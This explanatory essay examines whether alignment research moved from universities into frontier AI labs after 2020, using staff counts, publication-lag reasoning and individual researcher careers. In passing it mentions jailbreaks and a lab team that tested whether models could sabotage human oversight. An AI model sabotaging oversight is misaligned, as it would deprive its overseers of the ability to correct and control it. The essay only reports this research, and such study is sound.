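# The migration of alignment research from academia into frontier AI labs since 2020

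## What is said to have moved, and how a move can be measured

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers or users intend. After its initial training on internet text, a language model will continue a slander or a piece of malware just as readily as a recipe. Alignment researchers look for ways to train, test and constrain the model so that it helps with the recipe but refuses to write the slander or malware. University groups and small independent institutes did much of the early work, alongside a few teams in companies. Since 2020, a growing number of people in the field have worked inside the companies that train the largest models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

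One view of this change is that researchers who work alongside the people training a model get safety techniques into use sooner. Another is that these companies' papers mostly record decisions their staff made long before. Any test of either view depends on what one counts.

Alignment is narrower than AI safety, and many of the available counts cover the wider field. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) surveyed work on "safe AI development", defined as building systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. Its categories include tests for dangerous capabilities, which even a perfectly obedient model could have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions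 may be the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's, depending on the context.

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Where that limit lies is a matter of convention. Delaney and colleagues focus on companies whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as a frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

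### Where a safety technique can enter

The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that produces a deployed model, from pretraining through post-training to release checks. A safety technique can enter at several points, and where it enters affects how soon it can reach users.

In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language and fact from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Safety work at this stage means choosing the data. Removing virology papers, for instance, may make the model less able to assist with dangerous biology. Filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and at this scale some errors get through. The filter also has to be ready before training starts, so developers can only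 apply later ideas to the next model.

Developers apply most alignment techniques during post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those they rated highly. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to handle them. Developers typically alternate between such methods and tests until the model meets their specification, so they can add a new method at several points without repeating the pretraining run.

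Filters are programs added to a finished model. One can screen what users type and another what the model produces. A developer can also monitor the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that some models write before they answer. Filters require extra computation, but a developer can add or replace one after release without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

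Release checks are the tests a developer runs before letting outsiders use a model. Staff search for inputs that provoke harmful behaviour, measure dangerous capabilities and, more rarely, examine the model's internals. In 2025, Anthropic began analysing internals for evidence of "intent" and of the model's awareness of its situation. The checks don't alter the model themselves, so their effect depends on what the developer does with the results.

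Adoption here means that a developer uses a technique in training or serving a model that it releases to outside users, and says so. Release checks don't fit this definition well, and the nearest equivalent is a statement that the developer ran the check on a model it then released. Requiring a statement lets outsiders verify adoption but misses any use that developers don't disclose. For example, researchers have worked for years on using AI to help people judge answers too complex for them to judge alone, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the extent of these methods' use in training the most advanced models "is not publicly known". The extent of use is clearer for some other techniques. Adversarial training is used in almost all leading models, while interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's internal computations, have had little use in production.

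### The field in 2020

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, and it published mainly within academic machine learning. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford mixed technical papers with philosophy and policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit in Berkeley, worked on the mathematics of idealised agents. OpenAI and DeepMind (part of Google since 2014) already had safety teams. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic later, in 2021.

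*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) catalogues research on the safety of "transformative" AI, roughly AI powerful enough to remake society. It names two university centres, CHAI and FHI, and two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, as the largest contributors to technical work from 2016 to 2020. Organisations with a declared safety focus accounted for only 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Including the papers Riedel and Deibel found from everyone else, the totals were 92 and 82. They could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it, partly because recent papers are slow to reach such a list.

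How academic the field looked depended on which work was counted as part of it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2017 estimate of fewer than 100 people working on AI safety worldwide, but its own model also includes the work of academics in adjacent areas. The essay estimates that their contribution is at least on the same order as the effective altruism movement's investment in the field, with high confidence that the contribution is notable and low confidence in the particular numbers.

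A researcher commenting on Riedel and Deibel's database pointed out that it included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers robust, but omitted another robustness paper from the same year by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, with four times the citations. The main difference, the commenter wrote, was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers conceded that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers, and added the missing paper despite doubting that it met their criteria. If the objection is right, the 2020 baseline understates the universities' contribution, and a later count with the same bias would miss part of any shift away from them.

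So "from academia into the labs" is only partly accurate. MIRI was never part of academia, and the labs were doing important alignment work by 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on learning from human preferences. By 2020 MIRI did not publish its research by default, so withholding results did not begin with commercial products.

### People, papers, influence and access

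Four things could have moved: people, papers, influence and access to the models that matter. Each can move without the others.

The most obvious claim is that people have moved, and headcounts at two dates would settle it if there were agreement on whom to count. But staff numbers are a poor guide to papers, because researchers can change employers and stop publishing, or keep publishing at the old rate with a new affiliation. The two can diverge widely even when no one changes employer. Apart from blog posts, for example, MIRI's only 2020 entries in the database were papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier.

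Papers are easier to count but harder to assign to an organisation. Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to every listed organisation that employed an author or was acknowledged as a funder, and split the credit equally. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper as a company's if the company published it on its website or if the first author gave the company as an affiliation. If a paper's first author is a doctoral student at CHAI and its last author works at DeepMind, the equal split gives DeepMind half the credit, while the first-author rule gives it none unless the paper also appears on DeepMind's website. A researcher who compared an early count made one way with a later count made the other could find a migration, or miss one, only because the counting method changed.

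Influence is usually measured by citations. A lab that publishes few papers can still receive most of the citations, and the share can shift even if the number of papers does not change. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor measure of its importance. Papers on the border of the field can dominate the totals because they have a wider audience, and older papers have had more time to accumulate citations.

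Access is the least visible of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through models they can query or fine-tune over the internet, to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. A researcher with query access can study what a model does. Studying its internals requires the weights, and testing a new data filter on a frontier model requires a pretraining run, which in practice means working for or with the developer. Academics could therefore become less able to do alignment research even if none of them changed jobs, because the best models became closed or too expensive to reproduce. Downloadable models can restore some of that ability, and the report estimated in early 2026 that the best of them were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. The importance of access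 also varies by topic. In the view of Delaney and colleagues, improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models, which makes the subject a good fit for universities.

Co-location means doing research inside the organisation that runs the pipeline. Its supposed advantage also comes from access to that organisation's models, data and staff.

### Three dates and a signed lag

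Three dates matter in finding out whether co-location speeds up the path of a technique that is both deployed and published. The decision date is when a developer resolves internally to use the technique, the deployment date is when the developer first releases a model that uses it, and the publication date is when a description first becomes public. Outsiders usually see only the deployment and publication dates, and the deployment date they see is the first known one, since the developer may have used the technique in earlier models without saying so.

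Publication dates also need a rule. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance but change the date once a journal or conference publishes the paper. Their example is "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that had been available since at least 2017 but counted as a 2020 publication. That convention would introduce a three-year error when measuring adoption, so the date to use is the first public appearance in any form.

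The signed lag is then the date of first known deployment minus the date of first publication, so it is positive if publication came first.

Two invented cases show how to measure the lag between a method's publication and the release of a model that uses it. In the first, a university group posts a training method in March 2023 and a lab releases a model trained that way in September 2024, so the lag is plus 18 months. In the second, a lab's own researchers devise a method, and the lab releases a model trained with it in June 2023 but doesn't publish the paper until February 2024, so the lag is minus 8 months.

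The decision date drops out of the calculation, but it still shapes the result. One can write the lag as

signed lag = (deployment − decision) − (publication − decision).

The lab took 5 months to get its own method to users and 13 months to tell anyone how the method worked, so the difference is 5 minus 13, or minus 8 months. An outsider who knows only the difference cannot work out either number.

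### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that working inside a lab speeds adoption. A researcher there can test a method on the models the lab intends to release and hand working code to the team that trains them. That team doesn't have to find the paper and reproduce the result first. If this is right, techniques developed inside labs should have shorter adoption lags than those developed outside.

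The second is that labs publish techniques after they start using them, waiting until after release or until the method has lost its commercial value. If so, techniques developed inside labs should show negative lags, meaning they were used before they were published.

The two are compatible, and the invented cases satisfy both. The lab's method reached users five months after the decision to use it, while the university's method reached them 18 months after it first appeared. The lab's paper came out eight months after its method reached users, too late for outsiders to use it to examine the method before release.

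The two hypotheses are compatible, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, because every negative lag is also a short one. If the lab had delayed its paper by another year, the lag would have fallen from minus 8 to minus 20 months and the gap between inside and outside techniques would have widened, but no user would have got a safer model any sooner. Delaying publication also shortens positive lags. A short lag is therefore good evidence of fast adoption only where other evidence, such as staff testimony or a dated internal record, shows when the work began. Lab techniques with long positive lags would be easier to interpret, since they would count against both hypotheses.

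A technique's commercial value can also affect how quickly labs adopt it. Delaney and colleagues point out that RLHF began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, so a company had commercial reasons to adopt it wherever it came from. If labs favour research that improves their products, their own techniques will show short lags partly because of what they chose to work on. A fair comparison would match techniques from inside and outside the labs by commercial value, but there may be few such pairs.

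Lag cannot be calculated for some techniques. A university method that no developer ever uses has a publication date but no deployment date, so any average excludes it and makes the outside route look faster than it is. Methods that a lab uses but never describes have no publication date, so the average excludes them too. Their absence hides the most extreme cases of what the late-record hypothesis predicts.

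## How many people work on safety inside the labs

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety research in 2022. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) puts the total at about 600, spread across 67 active organisations. The totals cover more than alignment research because they include AI security and model evaluations. He estimated that another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, including 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind. The figures below exclude this group.

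To estimate each organisation's size, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its research output, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the labs he also used published research agendas, and he counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability.

His guesses are rough. The first version of his table listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, in two rows, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40. After a reader noticed, he replaced them with a single row of 30, the same number he gives for Google DeepMind. He gives 15 for OpenAI, the same as for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge.

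### How fast the field grew

McAleese wanted to chart the field's size from 2010 to 2025, but he had only each organisation's present size and founding date, so he counted each one at its present size for every year since its founding. An exponential curve fitted to the resulting totals rises by 21% a year, which means the field doubles in a little over three and a half years.

Assuming constant team sizes inflates the totals for the early years. The data lists 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year DeepMind started. When a reader objected that the 2015 total looked too high, McAleese agreed and said the constant sizes were the reason. The data also lists 40 safety FTEs at Anthropic from 2021 onwards, yet in April 2022 Anthropic described its entire team as around 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). For the data to be right,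 every employee would have had to work full time on technical safety.

In his 2022 post, McAleese had instead assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows linearly to its present size. The different methods make the two estimates hard to compare. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. But the rows of the 2025 table add up to 386 for 2022, and growth from 386 to the 604 active FTEs listed for 2025 is only 16% a year.

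Part of the increase in the 2022 figure comes from organisations that McAleese had missed the first time. One reader pointed out that his revisions to past years had consistently gone upwards, and inferred that the present count might also be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that the added organisations explained some of the revision and the constant sizes some more.

### The labs' part of the total

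Sorting McAleese's rows by type of employer gives a rough picture of where people worked at the start and end of the period. A few rows, such as a student group at Harvard, could fit more than one category, but not enough to change the pattern.

| Employer | FTEs in 2020 | Share | FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, from 2021, Anthropic | 45 | 29% | 85 | 14% |
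| University groups | 84 | 55% | 131 | 22% |
| All other organisations | 25 | 16% | 388 | 64% |
| Total | 154 | | 604 | |

The labs' 85 FTEs in 2025 consist of 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Counting Meta's new safety team would add 5. On these numbers, the field shifted from universities to non-profits, start-ups and government bodies, while the labs' share halved. The largest single employer in the table is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs.

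That is the opposite of what one would expect from a migration into the labs, and the assumption that organisations stayed the same size does not explain it. If we instead assume that every organisation grew in a straight line from one person, as in the 2022 post, the total for 2020 falls to about 80, but the labs still have about a third of it.

The result depends much more on whether 85 is a reasonable figure for 2025. If the 2020 shares are right, the three labs would have needed a combined total of about 215 safety researchers in 2025 to keep their 29% share.

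Several readers thought McAleese's lab figures were too low. One was surprised by how low they were for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating the numbers at companies that had grown so quickly. He also acknowledged that his method excludes staff who work on safety only some of the time, and that a lab may have many of them.

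McAleese may also have undercounted safety researchers at universities. A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, wrote that it had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had listed 10. He added that many academics work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organisation, and that Chinese groups were notably missing. McAleese agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. Correcting the count would therefore raise the labs' share only if he had undercounted their staff by a larger proportion than everyone else's. Other counts suggest that he may have, though they use different definitions.

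### Google DeepMind's own figures

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team works on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) In August 2024 the team announced that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024 (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*). When asked how large the team was, one member said that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted as a member.

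The team grew by 39% and then by a further 37% between the start of 2023 and August 2024, or by a factor of about 1.9 in 20 months. A team of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would therefore have had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023 and added between 14 and 24.

That is growth of close to 50% a year, more than twice the rate McAleese fitted to the whole field. His data show none of this growth because they list Google DeepMind at 30 throughout. His 2025 figure is also at the bottom of the range the team itself considered defensible a year earlier.

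The team member who supplied the growth figures said he chose the boundary arbitrarily, though he expected other boundaries to give similar results. The percentages combine outside hires with transfers from elsewhere in Google, and only outside hires could be part of a migration from academia. They also begin in 2023, so they don't show how much the team grew in the first three years of the period.

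The team has continued to recruit. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised several roles, mainly in London and San Francisco, without giving a headcount. They promote the access that comes with co-location, including information about how Google made its models and a great deal of computing power. They also expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. In an earlier hiring post, the Google DeepMind team described people as by far its biggest bottleneck, which suggests that it would have grown faster with more suitable candidates.

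### Anthropic

Anthropic has grown from around 40 people in April 2022 to a company of thousands. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson put its staff at roughly 2,000 in February 2026, in a column that a blog reposted as *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The prospectus for its share offering, filed that October, implies a much larger number. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months, and total revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Dividing the total by the per-employee figure gives 5,000 employees, and including revenue from the last quarter of 2025 would raise the result. This estimate is rough because it depends on whether Anthropic divided by its average staff over the year or by its staff at the end.

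The major labs declined to tell Olson how many people they have working on safety, so she used estimates from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. She published them in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work was to make AI safe and trustworthy. It found 119 at Anthropic and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI.

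This method could overcount safety staff because Glass.ai deliberately included safety fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties (which pay outsiders for finding flaws), and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff". It could also undercount them because it missed anyone whose safety work left no public trace.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic made the most specific objection, saying that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its staff spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

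That may well be true. A researcher who spends most of the week training a model and one day improving how it refuses dangerous requests does not look like a safety employee on LinkedIn. If the labs have many such people, headcounts understate both the amount of safety work and how closely it is tied to the training pipeline. But the claim is also convenient for a company that has not published a figure, and outsiders cannot check it. Olson took the companies' silence as a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim. A more charitable explanation is that the boundary is hard to draw, although Google DeepMind's team had managed to give a range.

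If McAleese is right about everyone else, replacing his 85 FTEs at three labs with the 373 people Glass.ai found at four raises the labs' share of the field from 14% to about 42%. His data put that share at 29% in 2020. The calculation is unfair to the other organisations because it uses a generous definition of safety staff inside the labs and a strict one outside. But it shows that the choice of count determines whether the labs' share appears to have halved since 2020 or grown by nearly half.

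### OpenAI

OpenAI's teams have been less stable than Google DeepMind's. In 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and the company promised it a fifth of its computing power, a promise that was later disputed. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, in 2024, and both leaders left. It reportedly disbanded a separate Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

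These dates show that OpenAI reorganised its safety work, but not how many people stopped doing it. When a company dissolves a team, its members may leave, move to other safety teams or take up product work. A company can also form a new team entirely from people who already worked on the same problems. McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI does not help, because his method applies it to every year from 2016 and so does not reflect Superalignment's creation or end.

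OpenAI told Olson that it had large and growing teams working on safety, but the Mint version of her column gives no separate Glass.ai estimate for the company. Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from the total leaves 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together.

### Safety staff as a share of the company

A safety team can grow quickly while its share of the company's staff shrinks. By one estimate, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or nearly 80% a year. A hypothetical safety team that grew from 15 people to 60 over the same period would have fallen from 5% of the staff to 2%, and would have needed 150 people to stay at 5%.

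A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that, across the whole field, the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety. If both rates held, the number of safety researchers would double in less than four years, but the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by about 7 to 14% a year.

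Glass.ai's figure of 373 safety staff for 2026 is about 3% of the more than 11,000 people it estimated were working at the four labs. If Anthropic had about 2,000 employees at the time, its 119 safety staff were about 6% of the company, while safety staff at the other three labs averaged less than 3%. Olson puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, so its AGI team of 30 to 50 people would be roughly 1% of the lab.

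The number of safety staff matters more for tracking the migration of researchers, because 20 people who leave universities for a lab have moved no matter how many other people the lab hires that year. The share of a lab's staff who work on safety may be a better guide to how much influence they have when they compete with other teams for computing time or try to delay a release.

Neither figure measures influence very well. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for its Claude models, and that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She was criticizing how little the companies spend on projects that earn them public credit, but her examples also suggest that a lab with 100 safety staff may not get twice as much safety work into its models as one with 50.

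### What counts as safety work

McAleese's estimate for Anthropic is 40 and Glass.ai's is 119, partly because the company hired people in the months between the two estimates and partly because they counted different kinds of work. McAleese looked for teams doing technical safety research full time. Glass.ai included people who align models with human values, as well as anyone who makes AI tools secure or stops chatbots from worsening a user's mental illness.

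Even within one lab, the count depends on which teams are included. Google DeepMind's team of 30 to 50 belongs to a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation. According to Shah and colleagues, that organisation also includes Gemini Safety, which does safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which works on aligning models with people who hold different values and viewpoints. The figure of 30 to 50 excludes staff who work on present-day safety or on making models robust to attack.

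Limiting the count to work on long-term risk is awkward for this history because it omits teams like Gemini Safety. Training Gemini to behave as its developers intend is alignment work by almost any definition, and it happens inside the training pipeline. If co-location speeds up adoption, one would expect to see the effect in these teams. Counts based on publications also tend to miss their work, since turning existing methods into working safeguards seldom produces a paper.

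Other boundaries fall within a single team. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside summary of the lab's safety work, lists a mitigations group that trains models to refuse harmful requests, defends them against jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) and bans accounts. Refusal training changes how the model behaves, while banning an account changes only who can use it. A count by team has to include both kinds of work or neither, and a count by individual would require knowing how each person divides their time.

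The total depends most on whether security staff are counted. They protect a company's systems from intruders and its models' weights from theft, which matters for safety because a thief could remove the safeguards, but their work can be much the same as it would be at a bank. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Under a strict definition of alignment research, the move added nobody to the field. Under one as broad as Glass.ai's, many of the 150 might qualify. Counting all of them would raise Anthropic's total from 119 to about 270, although none of the increase would come from researchers leaving universities.

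## Where the labs' alignment researchers came from

Tracing where the labs' alignment researchers came from requires career records, because a headcount doesn't distinguish a professor who left a university for Anthropic from a programmer who left a bank. Economists have assembled large sets of these records for AI researchers and computer scientists, but they don't separate out people who work on alignment. The evidence on alignment researchers comes mostly from a handful of individual careers.

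### AI researchers in general

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known figures on AI research's shift to industry in *Science* in 2023, and Eastwood summarised them for MIT's business school in *Study*. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. This second measure can overstate industry's contribution, since a paper by nine academics and one Google employee counts in full.

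Both series stop in 2020, so they describe a shift that had largely happened before the labs' alignment teams began to grow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) carries the PhD figures forward, using an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. Industry took 77% of new AI PhDs in 2022, the highest share on record, but only 65% in 2024. The number of people going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. (Stanford HAI's summary calls industry's share flat, but its own data show a flat number and a falling share.)

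Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. It at least shows that new AI PhDs were slightly less likely to choose industry in 2024 than in 2020. But a first academic job is often a temporary postdoc, and some of the 145 may leave for a company when it ends.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, partly avoid this problem by checking where people worked three years after their degree. They matched about 150,000 people who had published computer science papers to online professional profiles. Among those with PhDs, 39% of the 2005 cohort were in industry after three years, compared with 53% of the 2020 cohort. The share at six large technology firms rose from 5% to 11%, and the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%. The six firms include Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not OpenAI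 or Anthropic, so the six-firm figures exclude moves to two of the three main frontier labs.

Miserocchi and colleagues studied whether companies were actively recruiting researchers or just receiving people who already preferred industry. They used decisions at ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes its referee reports public, to compare authors whose first submission the conference accepted with authors it rejected. They weighted the rejected group to match the accepted one on referee scores, age and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. If the weighting made the two groups comparable, companies were using publications to identify talent before universities had offered these people permanent jobs.

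Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the US to government employment records in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4%, with the highest rates among the young. Pay is an obvious reason, since by 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, roughly five times as much as the top 1% in universities.

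This dataset counts any employer outside higher education as "industry", so a researcher who left a university for MIRI, a non-profit, would count as having moved to industry. The definition hardly matters for AI as a whole, but it would matter a great deal for alignment because non-profits and government institutes employ a large part of the field.

Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving for industry, researchers published 64% fewer papers than those who had switched between academic employers. Tracking the migration through the affiliations on papers would therefore miss many of the people who moved. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential.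 Some of that decline could reflect work that companies kept private.

### Eight careers

The table lists eight well-known alignment researchers and the moves they made from 2020 onwards, grouped by where they came from.

| Researcher | Came from | Went to | Year | Kept a university post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | Faculty, New York University (NYU) | Anthropic | 2022 | Yes |
| Roger Grosse | Faculty, University of Toronto | Anthropic | By 2023 | Yes |
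| David Duvenaud | Faculty, University of Toronto | Anthropic | 2023 | Yes, and returned to it |
| Anca Dragan | Faculty, University of California, Berkeley | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | New PhD, University of California, Berkeley | DeepMind | 2020 | Had none |
| Ethan Perez | New PhD, NYU | Anthropic | 2022 | Had none |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic | 2023 | Had none |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, then OpenAI | OpenAI, then Anthropic | 2021 and 2024 | Had none |

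The four professors took leave from their universities or held both posts, and none resigned to join a lab. Duvenaud went back to Toronto after running a team at Anthropic that tested whether models could sabotage human oversight.

Three of the four also changed subject around the time they moved. Grosse was best known for work on how neural networks learn, and Duvenaud for a type of network that models continuous change. Bowman came from computational linguistics and began leading an alignment group at NYU in 2022, the year he went on leave. In these cases, the universities mainly lost experienced machine learning researchers who might have taken up alignment anyway, rather than established alignment programmes. Dragan's move is a clearer example of alignment research migrating, because she was already working on how machines can infer what people want and was one of the faculty at CHAI,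 the Berkeley centre.

Shah and Perez had both worked on alignment as doctoral students. Shah was at CHAI, and Perez studied how to find and fix bad behaviour in language models. They went to labs straight after their PhDs, at a time when about seven in ten new AI PhDs were going to industry. Whether that counts as migration depends on what they would otherwise have done. Doctoral programmes exist partly to train people for jobs elsewhere, and a university that graduates an alignment researcher can admit another student.

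A professor, who might have supervised a dozen such students, is harder to replace. NYU lists Bowman as still advising research there during his leave but not accepting new students. Ahmed raised the same concern about AI as a whole, telling Eastwood that the flow of talent into industry leaves fewer academics to train the next generation. A few faculty moves could therefore reduce university research for years, even if they barely changed the number of people at the labs.

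Hubinger came from MIRI rather than directly from a university. Leike had moved from academia to a lab well before 2020. He finished a PhD in Australia in 2016 and joined DeepMind after a short stay at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His later moves to OpenAI and then Anthropic gave each a new alignment leader but did not add to the labs' combined staff. The OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic also moved from one lab to another, so part of Anthropic's early growth in safety research was a transfer from a competitor.

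### Moves out of the labs

Some researchers also move from industry back to academia. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of AI researchers who left academia stayed in industry over the next five years, which implies that about 30% did not.

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers on learning from human preferences. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, and in 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute appointed him its head of AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at both OpenAI and DeepMind, went to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. Government institutes can offer such researchers the chance to test frontier models before release, which universities usually can't.

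Jacob Steinhardt took a less direct path. He spent time at OpenAI before joining the Berkeley faculty in 2019. In 2024 he co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and moved much of his effort there from the university. Transluce is neither an academic institution nor a frontier lab.

Of these people and the eight in the table, only Duvenaud returned from a lab to a university after 2020. The others who left the labs went to non-profits or governments. This is consistent with McAleese's data, in which organisations that were neither universities nor frontier labs grew fastest. A few careers can't confirm the pattern, but they suggest that someone who wants to leave a lab and keep working on alignment now has several alternatives to a faculty job.

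### Joint posts and fellowships

Many people can't be assigned solely to academia or to a lab. Bowman, by his own account, works on technical AI safety at Anthropic, is on long-term leave from NYU, and led NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. Yet NYU (2026) still named him among the group's leaders in July 2026, when it announced that Microsoft had chosen the group for a new alliance of outside teams that test AI systems. A survey of university groups could therefore include him four years after he began working at a lab.

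Whether a researcher counts as having left academia also depends on the data used. Akcigit and colleagues assign each researcher to the employer that pays them most, so a professor on unpaid leave at Anthropic would count as having left, even though the university's staff list would still include them. Part-time arrangements add to the uncertainty. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–16 to 11.5% in 2017–21, and both figures are probably too low because the records miss most consulting income.

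Fellowships also put people who don't work for a lab under the supervision of those who do. MATS, an independent programme, pairs early-career researchers for a few months with experienced mentors from labs, universities and non-profits. Sam Bowman's MATS profile describes him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff on leave from NYU, with interests that include red-teaming and deception by AI systems. Bowman has stopped taking new doctoral students at NYU, but he can still supervise newcomers through MATS as an Anthropic employee.

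Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows programme in late 2024. It gives people from outside the company a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor on Anthropic's staff for several months. Anthropic has hired some fellows afterwards, so the programme is partly a recruitment channel. Anyone counting the lab's publications has to decide whether to include fellows' papers.

Fellows do not necessarily get the access that is supposed to make co-location useful. When Anthropic set up its programme, it expected fellows to work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces. A fellow might meet an Anthropic researcher every week and choose a project that Anthropic cares about, yet never see the data or code behind Claude. For most practical purposes, that fellow is like a graduate student with a well-connected supervisor. The lab gains influence over which problems the fellow works on.

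The shift from doctoral training to fellowships may be more important than the faculty moves. A doctoral student usually spends years in a university department and has some freedom to pursue a question that no company wants answered. A fellow has a few months to produce a result, under a mentor who often works for the company whose models are under study. But fellowships admit people who would never have started a PhD, and they can expand much faster than a department can hire professors. Without figures on what fellows do next, it is hard to tell how much the programmes replace university training and how much they add to it.

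### The people missing from the list

The table's eight researchers would be only about 2% of the 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai found at four labs, and they are not a random sample. Professors have public web pages and their moves make news, so they are probably heavily overrepresented in any such list. Half of the table's names came from faculty posts, but that is not evidence that half of the labs' alignment researchers did.

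Because the list consists of well-known researchers, it also favours people who publish or who went on to lead teams, and leaves out those who joined a lab, disliked it and left within a year.

Several leading alignment researchers never held an academic post. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish the study of neural networks' internals, did not complete a university degree. Neel Nanda, who came to lead a Google DeepMind team in the same area, entered the field after an undergraduate degree in mathematics. Either might have become an academic if universities had been the main place to do such work.

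A better test would start with everyone doing alignment research at a lab on a given date and trace each person to their previous employer and last degree. Akcigit and colleagues came closest to this by linking employment records to names, but their method counts someone as a researcher only once they have published a paper. It would miss an engineer who moved from a software company to Anthropic and spent three years building safety filters without ever being named as an author.

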